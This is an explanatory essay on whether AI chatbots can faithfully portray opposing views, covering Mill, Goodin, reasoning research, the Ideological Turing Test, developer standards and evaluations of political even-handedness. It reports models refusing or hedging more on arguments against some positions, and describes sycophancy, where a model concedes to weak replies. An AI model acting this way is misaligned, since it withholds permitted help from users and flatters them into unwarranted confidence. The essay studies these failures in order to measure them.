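# Can an AI assistant stand in for people who disagree with you?

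## What does a disagreeing partner add to thinking alone?

Some people use an AI chatbot to stand in for people who disagree with them. For example, a woman who thinks her country should legalise assisted dying might want to know before a coming vote whether she is missing something, since her friends all agree with her. She could ask the chatbot for the best case against legalisation, have it play a hospice doctor who opposes the law and argue with the doctor, or ask it to set out the main positions side by side.

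The assistant's portrayal has to match what opponents of assisted dying think, and it has to be good enough to trouble her. If she asks for both sides, the answer should not quietly favour one. Experiments can test whether chatbots manage this, but most of them concern party politics in the United States. The question of what she would lose by thinking the matter through alone is much older.

An interlocutor is a conversation partner who can answer back, unlike a book. An AI opponent is a model that presents a view opposed to the user's, either at the user's request or because a developer designed it to.

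### Where the chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developer has trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment (a word or part of one). The program picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After this initial training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on scores for its own answers. This stage, called post-training, makes the model respond to requests instead of merely continuing text, and gives it a characteristic manner.

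A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers. It includes the user's message, the conversation so far and often company instructions that the user never sees. A prompt affects a single conversation and doesn't change the underlying model. A persona is a character assigned to the model in the prompt, such as the hospice doctor or a typical Republican voter.

So no opponent of assisted dying takes part in the woman's conversation. The model's training text includes a great deal by such opponents and a great deal about them by other people. Its portrayal of them may draw more on one than the other, and she cannot easily tell which.

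### Mill's case for the believing opponent

The second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) defends free expression, and much of it concerns what happens to someone who never meets an opponent. If that person's opinion is false, they lose the chance to correct it. If it is partly true, they miss the part of the truth that the other side holds. Mill argued that even an entirely true opinion becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth" if nobody contests it, and that its holder forgets the reasons for it and eventually what it means.

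Mill argued that a student can understand a theorem in geometry without ever hearing anyone deny it, because all the reasons lie on one side. In morals, politics and religion, the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons, and he reckoned that three-fourths of the arguments for any disputed opinion rebut whatever seems to favour a rival. He therefore concluded that someone who has learned only their own side of a dispute understands little even about that side. If such a person cannot refute the opposing reasons, or does not even know what they are, the rational course is to suspend judgment.

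Mill thought that reading the other side's arguments was not enough if they came from one's own teachers, who state them in their own way and attach refutations. He wrote that the learner "must be able to hear them from persons who actually believe them" and who defend them as well as they can.

An opposing view should be stated both accurately and forcefully. A believer knows what the view is, while a hostile teacher may garble it, and a believer also tries hard to win. But having one quality does not guarantee the other. A good barrister can argue forcefully for a client she privately thinks guilty, while a sincere but tired believer may state the view accurately and persuade nobody. A chatbot that lists the objections to assisted dying and answers each one as it goes is in the position of Mill's teacher, and may present them neither accurately nor forcefully.

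Mill did allow substitutes for real opponents. Where important truths have no opponents, he thought the thinker should imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find. He wished that teachers would devise "some contrivance" to make the difficulties as vivid as if a "dissentient champion, eager for his conversion" were pressing them on the learner. The Socratic dialogues were one such contrivance, and the school disputations of the Middle Ages had a somewhat similar purpose. Mill wanted contrivances for questions on which real opponents had died out, and thought it worse than absurd to pass up real ones when they offer themselves. An AI opponent looks like another such contrivance, but assisted dying still has plenty of real opponents, even though the woman doesn't know any.

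### Goodin's deliberation within

The political theorist Robert Goodin was more hopeful about what one person can do by thinking alone. Deliberative democrats hold that a decision is legitimate when it comes out of free and equal discussion among everyone it affects. That may be feasible in a small society but not in a country of millions. In *Democratic Deliberation Within*, Goodin (2003) surveyed the usual ways of adapting the ideal to large societies and found them flawed. For instance, a small sample of citizens may not reach the conclusion that the whole population would have reached. Arrangements that let everyone speak in public don't ensure that anyone listens. In an earlier version of the essay, quoted by Ralston (2010) in *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation*, Goodin wrote that they guarantee "everyone a voice but no one a hearing".

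Goodin proposed instead that citizens do much of their deliberating in their own heads, where they ultimately weigh reasons even in a meeting. They should make absent people "imaginatively present" by putting themselves in the position of others they have heard or read about and asking, "What would they say about this proposal?" Imagination even has a practical advantage over conversation, because speakers take turns, whereas a person can hold several perspectives in mind at once.

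Ralston stresses that Goodin wanted inner reflection to complement public discussion, not replace it, so Goodin's challenge to Mill is less direct than it first appears. Mill and Goodin disagree about how much a live opponent adds once someone has decent material for imagining opposing views.

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) analysed a citizens' jury, a panel of ordinary people who study a public question, on an environmental issue in Australia. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. This is some evidence that private reflection can change minds more than discussion does, but it comes from one jury on one issue, and the jurors did not spend the information phase alone. They visited the site, received briefings and could question witnesses, so they were reflecting on material that other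 people had just given them.

Imagining another person's perspective without new information works much worse. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 people, and about 68% predicted that participants who tried to adopt the other person's perspective would do better than those given no such instruction. The researchers then ran 25 experiments in which participants read emotions from faces, told real smiles from fake ones, detected lies or predicted a spouse's preferences. Adopting the other person's perspective did not reliably raise accuracy. If anything, it made participants less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. They relied less on their own viewpoint, but the judgments they made instead were no more accurate. Talking to the other person did help in the final experiment.

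None of these tasks involved reconstructing a political or moral position, so the result applies to Goodin's proposal only by analogy. Still, if people misjudge what their own spouses like after trying hard to imagine it, there is not much reason to trust what they imagine a stranger's reasons for opposing assisted dying to be. Epley adds in *Be Mindwise* that when groups are already in conflict, imagining the other side's view can push them further apart.

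### Why solitary reasoning leans

People who think alone lack information, and they also use the information they have in a lopsided way.

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly for communication. Speakers need arguments to convince listeners who will not take their word, and listeners need to evaluate those arguments to avoid being misled. A speaker has little reason to look for objections, because the listener will supply them. On this view, confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in favour of what one already believes, is a normal part of producing arguments. It becomes a problem when people reason alone, because they collect supporting reasons and stop at the first ones that seem good enough, with no listener to object.

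The experiments they review fit this picture fairly well. When people spent a few minutes thinking, with nobody challenging them, about a question such as whether restoring the military draft would increase America's influence, their arguments were superficial and they generally failed to anticipate objections. But when mock jurors who had reached a verdict saw an alternative one, nearly all of them could argue against it. People seem to be much better at finding flaws in other people's views than in their own.

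The most striking results come from the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and must choose which to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowel and the odd number, but most people overlook the odd number. About 10% of people get it right alone, while in groups the figure reached 80%. Transcripts show that most participants gave up their first answer only once someone had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, rather than just deferring to whoever seemed cleverest.

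The 80% is not a forecast for moral and political argument, because a person who finds the correct answer to the card task can prove it to the rest, and no one can prove a position on assisted dying that way. Mercier and Sperber also note that reasoning in a group does not help when its members already agree. Each adds reasons for the shared view, nobody criticises those reasons, and the opinion hardens. A chatbot that agrees with the woman could harden her opinion in the same way.

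The evolutionary part of the theory is contested. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, granted that reasoning may have begun as argumentation but held that humans have since used it for reflective thinking and for decisions about consequences. The dispute over origins matters little here, because the practical issue is whether people thinking alone can correct the bias. There is good evidence that they sometimes can.

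Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two purported studies of whether it deters crime, one confirming the reader's belief and one disconfirming it. Both groups found the study that supported their view more convincing, and their beliefs shifted in its direction. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) proposed that such biases arise because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, so making them consider those possibilities should reduce the bias.

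Two experiments tested whether considering the opposite reduces bias. In the first, people with firm views on capital punishment evaluated mixed evidence. Some were told to be as objective as they could. Others were told to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. In the second, which was about first impressions, participants chose questions to test a hypothesis about someone's personality, a task in which people tend to pick questions that will confirm the hypothesis. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected the bias more than simply being asked to be fair and unbiased.

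Wanting to be fair is not enough. A specific mental exercise worked better, and it did not require an opponent. This supports Goodin's view, within limits. The exercise improved how people weighed the evidence the experimenters gave them, but it could not introduce them to new arguments or teach them what the other camp believed.

### Four things an opponent supplies

A real opponent does several jobs at once, and a substitute might do some of them and fail at others.

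A disagreeing partner most obviously adds arguments the thinker had not considered. The source of these arguments hardly matters. A book can supply them, and a model trained on a large share of what people have written should be well placed to do so too. The risk is that the model produces a straw man, a weak version of a view set up to be knocked down, instead of a steelman, the strongest honest version of a view one does not hold. A reader new to the subject may not notice the difference.

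An opponent also knows what people who hold the view believe and why, which is different from having good arguments for it. A philosopher's strongest case against assisted dying may not be the one that moves most of its opponents, some of whom may care chiefly about the sanctity of life and others about pressure on disabled people. The philosopher's version may serve the woman better if she only wants to know whether she is right, but to understand her fellow citizens she needs fidelity, meaning a portrayal that closely matches what holders of the view believe and the reasons they give. One way to check fidelity is the Ideological Turing Test, which an outsider passes when people who hold a view cannot tell the outsider's statement of it from an insider's.

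A disagreeing partner can also challenge weak replies. When the woman says that safeguards will prevent abuse, a real opponent can ask which safeguards and refuse to move on until she answers. Books cannot do this, and people arguing with themselves rarely bother. A chatbot can answer back, but it may give way too easily because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. If it conceded at her first poor reply, she would become more confident for no good reason.

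The last thing a disagreeing partner adds is a sincere stake in the view. Psychologists distinguish authentic dissent, which comes from someone who holds the dissenting opinion, from a devil's advocate's performance of it. Mill plainly thought sincerity mattered. It is less clear that it still matters when an opponent has good arguments, describes the view accurately and doesn't back down. Experiments comparing devil's advocates with genuine dissenters address this question. One reason to expect a difference is that an objection is easier to dismiss when nobody means it. Another is that a person caught out in an argument by a hospice doctor with real patients, rather than by a chatbot playing one, may come away thinking better of hospice doctors.

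### Two measures

To test whether a conversation changes how someone feels about the other side, researchers often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Political researchers use it mainly to track affective polarization, the dislike of people on the other political side.

To compare results across studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. The result is Cohen's d:

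d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose people who have talked with an AI opponent rate the other party at 36 degrees on average, a comparison group rates it at 30, and the standard deviation is 20. Then d, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, is 6/20, or 0.3. By convention, about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average member of the higher group scores above 58% of the lower group at a d of 0.2, 69% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.8, so the groups overlap a good deal even when the effect is "large". d also depends on who took part, because the same six-degree difference would give a d of 0.6 if their ratings had half the spread.

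## What counts as a faithful portrayal of an opposing view?

Suppose someone who wants their country to abolish the death penalty asks a chatbot why anybody would keep it. The chatbot could easily answer with a straw man, saying that supporters want revenge and do not much care if the state sometimes kills an innocent person. Some supporter has probably said this, but quoting him exactly would still mislead the user about other supporters.

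A good answer is hard to specify because users may want different things. On assisted dying, for example, a user may want the strongest case for the opposing view or the case their neighbour would make, and the two may differ. A campaigner who has to address the whole country also needs to know how much people who hold that view differ among themselves.

### Three defences of the death penalty

An able advocate might put the case like this:

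> Punishment should be in proportion to the crime. A single murder can already bring a life sentence, so if prison is the heaviest penalty, a man who plans the murder of fifty people receives no extra punishment for the other forty-nine. This argument does not depend on deterrence, which research has not settled, or on saving money. Courts do convict innocent people, which is a good reason to reserve execution for the gravest murders and the most certain proof, but not to spare a killer whose guilt nobody disputes.

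The neighbour might say:

> He killed a little girl. She doesn't get another birthday, and her parents have to live with that. Why should he get three meals a day and a television for the next forty years, and why should I pay for it? Put him to death and he can't do it again.

A catalogue of supporters' reasons would read differently from either:

Many supporters of the death penalty think that murderers deserve to die. Some believe that executions deter other killers, and some mainly want to be sure that the murderer never kills again. Others appeal to scripture or to the wishes of victims' families. Some would execute only terrorists or people who murder children. Some accept the penalty in principle but do not trust the courts with it.

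These are illustrations, and only a survey could show how common each reason is.

The advocate is attempting a steelman, which has to be honest as well as strong, so the advocate drops the neighbour's complaint about paying for prison. That complaint is mistaken because long trials and appeals in the United States usually make a capital case cost more than a life sentence. A steelman also has to remain a version of the same view. If a chatbot dropped desert as an embarrassing reason and argued from deterrence alone, it might produce a better argument for the same law, but the neighbour would not recognise it as his.

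The neighbour's case portrays the neighbour more faithfully, including his mistake. A user who had read only the advocate's case would prepare replies about proportionality and standards of proof, then find that the neighbour wants to talk about a dead child. The catalogue would keep the user from treating one supporter as representative of all of them, but it gives each reason only a line and doesn't show how common each one is.

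### Steerable, distributional and Overton pluralism

AI researchers have a vocabulary that partly matches these aims. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, described three ways in which a model could reflect the differing values of the people it serves:

- A *steerable* model can answer from a particular perspective when someone specifies one.
- A *distributional* model gives different answers as often as a chosen population gives them.
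- An *Overton* model includes the whole spectrum of reasonable answers in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable.

The neighbour's case calls for a steerable model, which must be told which supporter to portray. The catalogue is close to an Overton answer, though to a narrower question than usual. An Overton answer to "Should we keep the death penalty?" would have to include abolitionists' views too. Someone also has to decide which answers are reasonable, and people who disagree about the death penalty may disagree about that as well.

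Distributional pluralism also requires a model to give each view in proportion to how many people hold it. If 40% of supporters gave desert as their main reason, a distributional model that answered as a supporter a thousand times would give that reason about 400 times. Researchers can check these proportions against surveys. Matching them does little for an individual user, who sees one answer and can't tell whether it is common. A list of reasons with percentages would be more useful to them.

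A model could be pluralistic in all three senses without ever producing a steelman, the case an expert advocate would make. A steerable model could portray such an advocate on request, but it would satisfy the definition equally well by portraying a mediocre one.

### Rapoport's rules

In *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking* (2013), which the blog kottke.org excerpted in *Tools for thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gives critics a method for avoiding straw men. He credits it to the social psychologist and game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticising, the critic must restate the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic must then list points of agreement, especially unusual ones, and mention anything they have learned from the target.

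Under Rapoport's first rule, a critic should restate the target's position so well that the target would be grateful. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport's First Rule and Efficient Reading*, pointed out that writers almost never follow this rule, and he thought that doing so may often not be worth the effort. He also thought it could save a great deal of time for readers who want a quick first impression of a debate. A chatbot can restate a position in seconds at the reader's request, so the remaining work is finding out whether the target would be grateful.

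The first rule makes the person who holds the view the judge of the restatement, which should catch most straw men. But a restatement can also pass by improving on the view. The neighbour might well thank the advocate for the argument about proportionality because it makes him sound more careful than he is, while he would at most nod at his own words read back to him. A person's thanks are therefore imperfect evidence that a portrayal is faithful, because people can endorse a flattering account of their reasons that does not describe how they came to hold the view or what would change their minds.

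### Caplan's chat room

The Ideological Turing Test deals with flattery better because its judges compare the outsider with real believers. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a post for Econlib (2011) after the economist Paul Krugman said in an interview that liberals could explain conservative views but conservatives could not explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, wanted to measure this. He adapted the original Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Caplan would join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would ask questions for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would do the same with five libertarians and libertarian readers. Caplan set no pass mark, but he offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman.

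Caplan described passing as the ability "to state opposing views as clearly and persuasively as their proponents". His procedure measures something slightly different, because a candidate passes by blending in. A candidate who argued much better than the five insiders might fail for that reason. The advocate's case for the death penalty would stand out among five of the neighbour's friends but might go unnoticed among five philosophers of punishment, where the neighbour would be the obvious impostor. The choice of insiders therefore determines which portrayal can pass. Caplan partly recognised this, and insisted on comparing intellectuals with other intellectuals, and people with others in their field. The catalogue would probably fail with any group of insiders, since people asked why they support the death penalty do not usually list other people's reasons.

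Caplan also thought that a pass was evidence about the disputed question. He argued that a position is less likely to be true if someone who can explain it correctly still rejects it. Even if that inference holds for people, it does not hold for chatbots. A model can write a convincing defence of the death penalty and then an equally convincing attack on it, so a pass would be evidence only of how well it portrayed the view.

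### When people take the test

Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, tried a version of the test within days by simulating liberal arguments. He reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He blamed this partly on readers being on their guard because they knew he was a libertarian. He also noted that he had not used much aggressive rhetoric. A courteous chatbot might fail in the same way, by giving all of the neighbour's reasons without expressing his anger.

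In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) recruited 203 people, mostly students, at a large American university. They hid participants' identities and randomly assigned each person to argue for their own side or the opposite side of a divisive issue, such as abortion law or public health mandates. Some wrote an essay alone. Others prepared for 25 minutes, then debated for 25 minutes by anonymous chat. Both debaters held the same opinion but argued opposite sides, so one was always pretending. At least three fellow participants judged each essay or debate. To win the main bonus, a participant had to be persuasive and avoid being taken for a pretender.

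The researchers mainly wanted to know how the exercise affected the people arguing. Those who argued the opposite side moved towards it by an average of 0.91 points on a five-point agreement scale after writing and 0.61 after debating, and most of the shift remained about two weeks later. They also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. Two weeks later, the researchers could still detect this warmth only among the debaters, and concluded that debate makes the effect last.

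The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Participants were not randomly assigned to debate or write. The debates ran in the 2023–24 academic year and the writing sessions in autumn 2024, just after a presidential election. The two groups had similar political leanings and feelings at the outset, but the election could still have affected the results. Only 13 people who had written for the opposite side completed the follow-up, and a direct comparison of the groups' changes in feeling found no clear difference. The finding that arguing the other side shifts opinions is better supported, because participants were randomly assigned a side to argue.

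The experiment has a different weakness as a measure of fidelity. The judges were the other people at the session, who did not have to hold the view they were judging. They earned their bonus by agreeing with the majority about who was pretending, so a judge who alone spotted a pretender would lose money. Some participants used language models while preparing, which makes it harder to say whose understanding the judges were assessing. Participants whom the judges found authentic or persuasive also did not reliably shift more than the rest.

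### How to run the test on a model

A proper test of a chatbot's defence of the death penalty needs to at least compare its answer with what real supporters write in response to the same question. It would help to add answers from abolitionists who do their best to pass as supporters. Without the chatbot, users would often have to imagine the opposing view themselves, so it matters whether the model does better than other outsiders, even if it falls short of a real supporter.

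The judges have to be supporters of the view being portrayed. The Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page describes them as "outside observers", which makes the test much easier, because an abolitionist judge may share the writer's stereotype of supporters and accept it as authentic. One commenter on Caplan's post suspected that a liberal posing as a conservative would find it easier to fool other liberals than to fool conservatives. The judges should also resemble the particular supporters the model is portraying, because philosophers and neighbours would catch different impostors.

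The organisers must conceal who wrote each answer, and removing names isn't enough when one of the writers is a model. A judge might guess from tidy paragraphs and flawless spelling that a machine wrote an answer, and vote against it without finding any fault in its account of the view. Matching the length and layout of all the answers would help, but heavy editing would also erase the neighbour's way of talking. The judges could instead say separately whether they think the writer holds the view and whether they think the writer is a person. Follow-up questions, which Caplan allowed for an hour, make the test harder than a single essay does.

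A pass means judges do no better than guessing. With one impostor among k real supporters, a guessing judge is right with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one in six in Caplan's chat room and one in two when a judge sees a single pair of texts. A test with few judges is too easy to pass. Suppose 20 judges each see one pair and 13 of them (65%) identify the model. If they were all guessing, 13 or more would be right about 13% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the organisers could not rule out luck and might pass a model that most of the judges had identified.

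It is better to fix a ceiling in advance, say a detection rate of 55%, and to collect enough votes to show that the true rate lies below it. The 95% margin of error for a rate near one half is about

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

where n is the number of independent votes. With 400 votes this comes to 4.9 percentage points, so a model that judges caught exactly half the time would just pass. The votes should cover many different texts, since 400 votes on one essay would vouch only for that essay.

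### The standards developers set themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has adopted Caplan's test by name. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should "provide the best case for most viewpoints if asked to do so" and should pass the Ideological Turing Test, which Anthropic takes to mean describing each side in a way its own members would "recognize and support". This treats writing a steelman and passing the test as the same achievement, although the advocate's case, the better steelman, would do worse than the neighbour's before a jury of neighbours. Anthropic's standard is closer to Rapoport's first rule than to Caplan's test, because nobody compares the description with a believer's own.

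Other parts of the same document conflict with a faithful portrayal of the neighbour. Anthropic also wants Claude to maintain factual accuracy, and the neighbour is wrong about the cost of prison. In a summary, the model can report his belief and correct it, but in character it has to repeat the mistake, leave it out or step out of the role. One of the traits Anthropic has used in training is to answer so that people could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". That is a sensible aim for the assistant's own voice, but any trace of that neutrality would give the model away in a test where it has to sound like a believer.

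In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, a much longer document that the company uses in training. It repeats the line about the best case for most viewpoints word for word, but its passage on political topics no longer mentions the Ideological Turing Test. The passage says Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which is roughly Overton pluralism. Companies that build products on Claude can change these defaults. The passage sets no standard for portraying a typical supporter or for conveying how common each reason is.

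OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI has quoted this sentence from it: "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum." This standard only covers willingness, so a model could meet it by writing a weak defence of the death penalty for anyone who asked. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI committed to the broader principle of keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. It revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, and the changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* cover matters such as teenage users and false premises, but not how to present opposing views.

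OpenAI and Anthropic both publish scores for how well their models meet these standards, and both use another model as the grader. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec, with GPT-5 Thinking as the grader. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied on 87% of them, but that figure covers everything from honesty to following formatting instructions, so it is a poor measure of how the model portrays opposing views. Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation, which compares a model's answers to mirror-image political requests, mainly uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. Neither score is based on judgments by people who hold the views in question. A grader that learned about death-penalty supporters from much the same text as the model it is grading may share that model's misconceptions about them, and would then mark a caricature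 as accurate.

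## How well do models argue the other side on request?

An abolitionist who asks a chatbot to defend the death penalty needs it to accept the task and argue as thoroughly as it would for abolition. Developers test this by sending a model opposite requests and comparing the answers. Current models score very well on these tests, but they do less well when researchers compare the models' arguments with those people have made on the same question.

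### Equal help for opposite requests

Anthropic's Paired Prompts evaluation consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics. The two requests in a pair concern the same topic but come from opposing perspectives, so one might ask for help with the Democratic position on healthcare and the other for help with the Republican one. Some pairs ask for an argument or a persuasive essay. Others ask for a story, a joke, a review of the evidence or the model's own opinion. The model answers each request on its own, and then a second model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main analysis) reads both answers and grades them on three criteria:

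- *Even-handedness*, the main criterion, is whether both answers are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- *Opposing perspectives* is whether an answer acknowledges the other side, either through qualifications such as "however" and "although" or by setting out the opposing view.
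- *Refusals* are requests that the model declines.

In Anthropic's November 2025 test of even-handedness, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The small gaps between companies mean little, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt (standing instructions from the company) that told them to be even-handed, and ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt.

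Those models are now old. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had all scored 99% for even-handedness, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tried 36 mirror-image prompt pairs of its own, and a judge model from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but cannot confirm it, because even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

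Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This suggests that the choice of grader matters fairly little, but two models can agree because they miss the same problems. Anthropic also found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such an answer might say only that the issue is complex, which would teach an abolitionist nothing about the other side.

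A more basic limitation is that two equally bad caricatures would get a high score, because the grader compares the two answers only with each other. Suppose one user asks for the case for the death penalty and another asks for the case against it. The model writes four paragraphs on deterrence for the first user and four on the cost of appeals for the second. The answers match in depth and evidence, so a grader should pass the pair. But a supporter who wants retribution for a child's murder would not find that reason in the first answer, and an opponent who thinks the state has no right to kill would not find that reason in the second.

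The second criterion, acknowledging the other side, can even count against fidelity. Opus 4.1 did this in 46% of its answers, more than any other model in the November 2025 results. Such acknowledgment is useful when someone wants information, but when they ask for the case for one side, it makes the answer closer to that of Mill's teacher, who presents the opposing view together with a refutation.

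Anthropic acknowledges several narrower limits. The pairs mostly concern current American politics. The evaluation covers a single answer to a short prompt, so it doesn't measure how models respond when the user argues back. It also compares answers to separate requests, so it doesn't measure how evenly a model treats both sides within one answer.

### Beyond English and American politics

Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, looked at a much wider range of users. They prompted 11 models from five countries in 16 languages, from Spanish to Swahili, on 14 topics such as immigration, healthcare and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten meant to be neutral, about 74,000 in all.

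The researchers' main measurement is the neutral point, the average position of the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). They used software to convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each combination, they then fitted a simple classifier to separate the model's own passages in favour from those against, and used it to place the neutral passages on the scale. Because the model's own passages define both ends of the scale, any shift between languages is relative to that model's account of the two sides.

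The neutral point depended more on the language than on the model. Of the variation attributable to language, topic or model, 62% involved the language and 12% involved the model. No language shifted the models in the same direction on every topic, and the 11 models moved in similar ways.

These percentages describe a small part of the total variation, because about 88% of it was between passages by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic. The prompts for those passages differed in wording, genre and the aspect of the topic they asked about, so some of this spread is unsurprising. But it still makes a single answer a poor guide to where a model usually stands. The researchers also translated each prompt phrase only once, so odd translations could explain some of the language effect. They probably don't explain all of it, because swapping near-synonyms within a language moved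 the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language.

The second measurement, which adapted Anthropic's method, matters more to a user who wants to hear the other side. Gemini 3 Flash compared 12,318 pairs of passages for and against the same thing and judged 14.5% of them uneven. The models did well on most topics, but all 11 did worst on gender, immigration and climate change, where only 60% to 75% of pairs passed. In uneven pairs, the side in favour got the better treatment 11.5 times as often as the side against. Amayuelas and colleagues also found that the passages against contained more hedging in every language, and that models refused to write them nearly three times as often as passages in favour, although most of the refusals came from three models.

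So a supporter of climate policy who asks for the case against it may get the weaker half of the pair, and the same goes for immigration and gender policies. This result calls for caution, partly because nobody checked the judge against human raters. When two other models graded the same pairs, the share that passed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across the three judges, though all three found the same weak topics and an imbalance in the same direction. Some prompts also asked for texts opposing "migration flows" or "gender policies", which are too vague to be anyone's position. On climate change, an uneven pair could reflect the evidence as well as the model's slant, because a model that sticks to the facts may have less to offer one side.

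### The same argument from five models

Even a model that helped both sides equally might give everyone who asked the same argument. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Argument Collapse* by comparing model and human essays on the same questions. Their main source was 195 debates, with 1,039 essays, from Room for Debate, a former *New York Times* feature in which several invited writers each answered a question in a short essay. For longer writing, they added 448 responses from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Both publications are American, but the questions go well beyond party politics.

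GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions. In the plain condition, a model saw only the question. In the diversified condition, it had to write several essays at once and vary their claims, supporting arguments and structure as widely as possible. In the position-guided condition, it received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymised biography, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective.

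Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then extracted each essay's main argument and judged whether pairs of arguments from the same debate substantially overlapped. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand, and the model agreed with each of them on 93%.

To measure variety, the researchers calculated a unique rate. An argument is unique if nothing else in its group substantially overlaps with it. Because a larger group offers more chances of a match, they compared groups at the same sample size. For an argument in a group of n, the probability that it has no match in a random sample of m arguments that includes it is

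C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

where d is the number of other arguments in the group that overlap with it, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The unique rate is the average of this probability over the whole group. For the main arguments in the newspaper debates, m was five, or the number of human writers if there were fewer than five.

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models gave essentially the same answer, that Americans should keep the hygiene that prevents disease and give up the neurotic pursuit of total sterility. Each argument matches another, so the models' unique rate is zero.

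Two of the nine human writers argued the same thing. If each of the other seven made an argument that nobody else made, d is 0 and the probability is 1 for each of those seven. For each of the two who overlap, d is 1 and the probability is C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. The human unique rate is then (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 9, or about 89%.

Across the 195 debates, 65.3% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments in the plain condition. In the *Boston Review* forums, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%. Memorising old debates does not seem to explain the gap, since the figures were still 84.0% and 35.6% in the six most recent forums, all published after Gemini's training cutoff.

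The 3.4% figure comes from comparing one representative argument per model across five models. Each model answered a question several times, and the researchers picked the representative argument from those answers. The figure therefore measures how much the models' typical answers agree, and leaves out any variety a user might see by asking the same model repeatedly. Newspaper editors who invite five people to a debate presumably look for people who will say different things, so five random readers would probably have repeated each other more. The gap is so wide that neither effect is likely to close it, but it would be wrong to conclude that people are about twenty times as varied as models.

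In the newspaper debates, 77% of the models' arguments substantially overlapped with something a human writer had said. But on questions with two clear sides, the models' essays took a strong stand less often than the human essays did (63.4% against 76.1%). Someone who wants to know what a committed opponent thinks could easily get a milder version of those views.

### Asking for variety, or for a particular person

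Asking for more arguments, in the diversified condition, raised the unique rate to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. Most models came close to the human rate, and Gemini exceeded it. On two-sided questions, the models also supported and opposed the proposition about as often as the human writers did.

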